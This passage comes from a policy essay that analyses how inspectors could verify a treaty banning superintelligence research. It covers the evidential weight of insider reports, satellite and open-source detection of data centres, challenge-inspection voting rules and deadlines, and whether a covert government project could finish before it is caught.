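The agencies' existing belief that Iraq was hiding weapons did as much damage as the source. An official who was already 70 per cent sure would be 95 per cent sure after a single report of the kind in the example, and would then be tempted to explain away contrary evidence such as a wall. An inspectorate could guard against this by recording the original source of every claim, questioning that person directly, and deciding in advance which physical facts would count against the story. It could not do any of this with a report from an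 intelligence agency that refused to reveal its source.

### Floods of reports, and reports without names

A government that was cheating could also make reports less useful by flooding the system with false ones about innocent countries. If this raised the chance of an innocent country being reported from 5 to 35 per cent, a report would raise the inspectors' estimate of the chance of a violation from 5 per cent to just under 6. Inspectors who visited 20 sites because of such reports would expect to find one violation, compared with six without the flood. A few people could do this, since two nearly doubled the number of tips the SEC received.

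Checkable details are the best defence against false reports. Suppose a real violation has a 10 per cent chance of producing a report with the serial numbers of undeclared chips, while the chance of a convincing fake about an honest country is only 0.1 per cent. One such report would raise the probability of a violation from 5 to 84 per cent, more than two vague reports would. The inspectorate could publish a list of the details it needs, as Melman wanted to do for missile parts. It should also keep some telltale features secret, as detectives do, so that a forger could not copy them all.

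Rotblat would have disregarded anonymous reports, whereas Scher and colleagues would accept them in the MIRI draft. Suppose that requiring names would deter three-quarters of the insiders who would report anonymously and prevent nine-tenths of false reports. The chance of hearing about a real violation would fall from 40 to roughly 10 per cent, and the chance of a false report from 5 to 0.5 per cent. A report would then raise the inspectors' estimate of the probability of a violation to 51 per cent instead of 30. But about nine in ten violations would go unreported, compared with six in ten under the MIRI rule.

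This seems unwise for a ban that one missed project could defeat, since a wasted inspection does much less harm. Rotblat's rule would also do little to stop a government's agents from filing false reports, because they could sign them and rely on the government to shield them from any penalty. Inspectors could instead accept anonymous reports as leads and use the same secure channel to question the informant. They might ask which door the night staff use or request a photograph of a particular meter, because someone who had never been inside would struggle to respond.

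### What can outsiders see?

An outsider can use public information to corroborate an insider's report. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and told Stalin so in a letter that April. Soviet spies in Britain had already sent similar news, so his letter was valuable mainly as independent support.

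Flyorov could learn something from silence because nuclear physicists normally published their results. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. Under a ban, inspectors would learn even less from silence, since honest researchers would also stop publishing once their work became illegal. Scher points out that the IAEA routinely analyses scientific literature, and he thinks an AI inspectorate could do the same. But he expects this to catch people who break the rules openly, such as those who publish forbidden research for ideological reasons.

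Satellite images are better at revealing construction. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, identified 119 apparent missile silos in commercial images of the desert near Yumen in China. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found a second field a few weeks later. The silos were about three kilometres apart in a grid, many under identical shelters. The American military command responsible for nuclear weapons responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

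The public discovery was still useful because other governments could look at the pictures without trusting American intelligence. But the pictures could not show how many silos would hold missiles. Similarly, a picture of a suspected data centre can't show what the chips inside are computing.

In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative imagined a blogger posting an image of a new building and a crowd of specialists assembling a persuasive but circumstantial case against it. It concluded that governments were not prepared to respond if their private assessment differed from the public one. An inspectorate might face a similar problem if amateurs demanded that it use one of its few inspections on a site it had good reason to think harmless.

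Epoch AI already uses satellite images, building permits and local legal documents to map large American AI data centres and record their costs, power and owners, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Inspectors could compare a map like this with a treaty's register of declared sites. Checking big sites is manageable because the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. For comparison, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts.

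That signal is shrinking, though. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. If this continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts. The MIRI draft would stop research into more efficient chips partly for this reason. A government could also hide its electricity use by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s.

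Smuggled chips may leave few public traces. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power appears in neither.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government might be able to conceal a large underwater data centre completely once it was running. Satellites would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if analysts were watching the yards that make pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Someone investigating an insider's report might therefore do better to search old satellite images than to take new ones.

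None of these methods would reveal a small research project. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could lawfully keep under the MIRI draft, draw about 21 kilowatts, as much as three electric cars charging at home. They need no building permit, and no chips would be missing from the register. If an insider reported that the owners were testing a forbidden training method, outsiders could confirm little more than that an office existed at the address. Even for projects that use thousands of chips, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods.

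The best evidence of small-scale research would be on the researchers' computers. Scher notes that research is difficult and people benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find records of the work. But inspectors have to get into the building before anyone deletes them.

### From a report to an inspection

The cooling engineer in the earlier example reported 400 undeclared H100s in a rented building and sent a photograph of their serial numbers. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectorate's Information Consolidation division would analyse her report alongside material from national intelligence agencies. A member state could then request a challenge inspection, or the Executive Council could propose one.

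Scher and colleagues propose that the council decide by consensus, while the If Anyone Builds It version requires only a majority. The two rules would have the same effect at first, because the council would have two members and a majority of two is both. If the building were in China, China could block the inspection under either rule. With five members, three could approve it under the majority rule even if China objected.

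Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is the reverse. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A superintelligence treaty would be much more useful to insiders if it copied this rule. Scher's later paper suggests avoiding a political veto another way, by letting an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, issue search warrants.

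Scher notes that no country has used the convention's right to a challenge inspection. Governments may fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or a hostile request in return. The right may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government with something to hide.

Once the council approved the inspection, China would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower, allowing up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. In the meantime, the coalition could watch the building, and officials from a member state could search anyone or anything leaving it. Both the accused country and the one requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, but this need not cause a delay because the inspectorate would keep lists of approved people.

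A day is too short to dismantle a site with 10,000 chips but may be long enough to empty a small one. The 400 H100s would fit in 50 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which one lorry could carry. The inspectors would then find empty racks and more cooling than an office needs, which would be suspicious but hard to call proof. To prevent this, officials would have to watch the exits from the first hour, so the coalition would need people stationed nearby. Watching the exits would not stop the staff from wiping their files, which they could do in minutes.

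A search that finds nothing should therefore reassure inspectors more if it had a better chance of finding a violation. Suppose they start with the 30 per cent probability of a violation that one report produced. If a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden data hall, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If it has a 30 per cent chance of finding forbidden research on a few legal chips, a clean result lowers it only to about 23 per cent.

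Inspectors could not keep going back, because both versions of the treaty allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If every inspection had a 30 per cent chance of success, the inspectorate could expect to find six violations before it reached the limit. This is probably enough for hidden data centres, but it would not be enough for small research groups, which could be anywhere. The council could raise the limit only by the same vote it needs to approve an inspection. But the limit protects governments from harassment, and they might refuse to sign without something like it.

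A government could also refuse entry. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites that it believed held evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Baker and colleagues say other states could presume that a country that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was in the building, but someone would still have to respond to the refusal.

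### How long would it take?

The table lists the stages of a report, from an insider's first suspicion to action against the project. The five days and the 24-hour deadline for access come from the draft treaty, and the other figures are guesses.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| An insider becomes suspicious and decides to report | 1 week | 6 months |
| The inspectorate checks the report | 3 days | 3 months |
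| The accused government explains itself | Skipped | 5 days |
| The Executive Council approves an inspection | 1 day | 1 month |
| Inspectors get into the site | 1 day | 1 day |
| They search it and analyse what they find | 3 days | 2 months |
| Governments agree on a response and carry it out | 1 week | 1 year |
| Total | About 3 weeks | About 2 years |

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because AI moves quickly. A government would have to acknowledge another government's concern within 36 hours and respond to it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the deadlines in the table cover only six days of the slow case. The insider's hesitation and the governments' arguments take up most of the rest, and no treaty can set a deadline for the hesitation.

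Past cases look more like the slow column. Inspectors reached Iran's Natanz site six months after the August 2002 announcement. The IAEA's board took until September 2005 to find that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the announcement.

The draft treaty would allow much faster action. After trying sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, member states could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it. In an emergency they could skip those first steps. But governments would want to be very sure before attacking a nuclear-armed country, and a 77 per cent probability from two reports would hardly be enough. They are likely to spend longer confirming the evidence when they are considering a stronger response.

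In the quick case, governments could stop the 400-chip project about a month before it reached the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. In the slow case, they would stop it well over a year after it passed the limit. That would be a serious failure of the treaty but not necessarily a disaster, because a project can pass the limit without building superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that companies and researchers have used openly since early 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the limit allows.

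### Could the project finish first?

Estimates of how soon a covert project could build superintelligence vary widely. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". Astral Codex Ten describes an unrestrained intelligence explosion taking a year or two. Both estimates seem to be for developers with far more chips than a covert project could hide.

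The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a rough way to adjust for this. Its best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If a leading developer would need six months to make some amount of progress, a covert project with a tenth of its computing power would need three years, or somewhere between 21 months and four years. If a further tenfold cut had the same effect, which the group does not claim, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would need 18 years, or between about six and 32.

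On these figures, inspectors who needed two years to confirm a report would usually finish in time, provided an insider noticed the project early. If the project needed three years and nobody became suspicious until halfway through, these inspectors would finish six months too late. The quick process would still finish with almost a year and a half to spare.

The amount of hidden computing power is uncertain too. According to a passage from the group's analysis quoted in a reader's comment, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. By the same sixfold rule, the project would take nearly eight times as long with 0.1 per cent as with 1.4 per cent. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

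A covert project could move faster than these estimates suggest if it stole a powerful model from a lawful developer instead of training its own, or if it learned new methods from lawful research. The group lists whether model theft can be prevented as an open question. But Scher informally expects a ban to cut the world's effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which would leave a covert team with fewer ideas to borrow.

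A slow project can still do harm if the ban lasts long enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, so a covert project that needed 18 years would probably finish too late to matter. Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades, so the same project could succeed while the ban was still in force. Inspectors would have many more chances to find it, but they would have to stay alert for decades.

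Exposing a project could also lead a government to start dangerous research sooner. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, has criticised Plan A for adding "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that a government could quickly turn to such research if the rules collapsed. The MIRI draft would also let countries keep using chips in monitored facilities. If inspectors caught a government with 400 hidden chips, it might expel the inspectors and use its hundreds of thousands of declared chips for the research.

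Inspectors could reduce both risks by asking for small, reversible steps before they were certain. After a single credible report, for example, they could ask the government to switch off the suspected site until they had searched it. If the report was false, the owner would lose a few days of computing and the coalition could pay compensation. The draft already requires declared chips to stay off when inspectors can't verify their use, and one method it lists would let the Executive Council disable them remotely. If that worked, the council could shut down a country's declared chips before telling its government what the inspectors had found. But the council would have to agree, and the accused government might have a seat on it.
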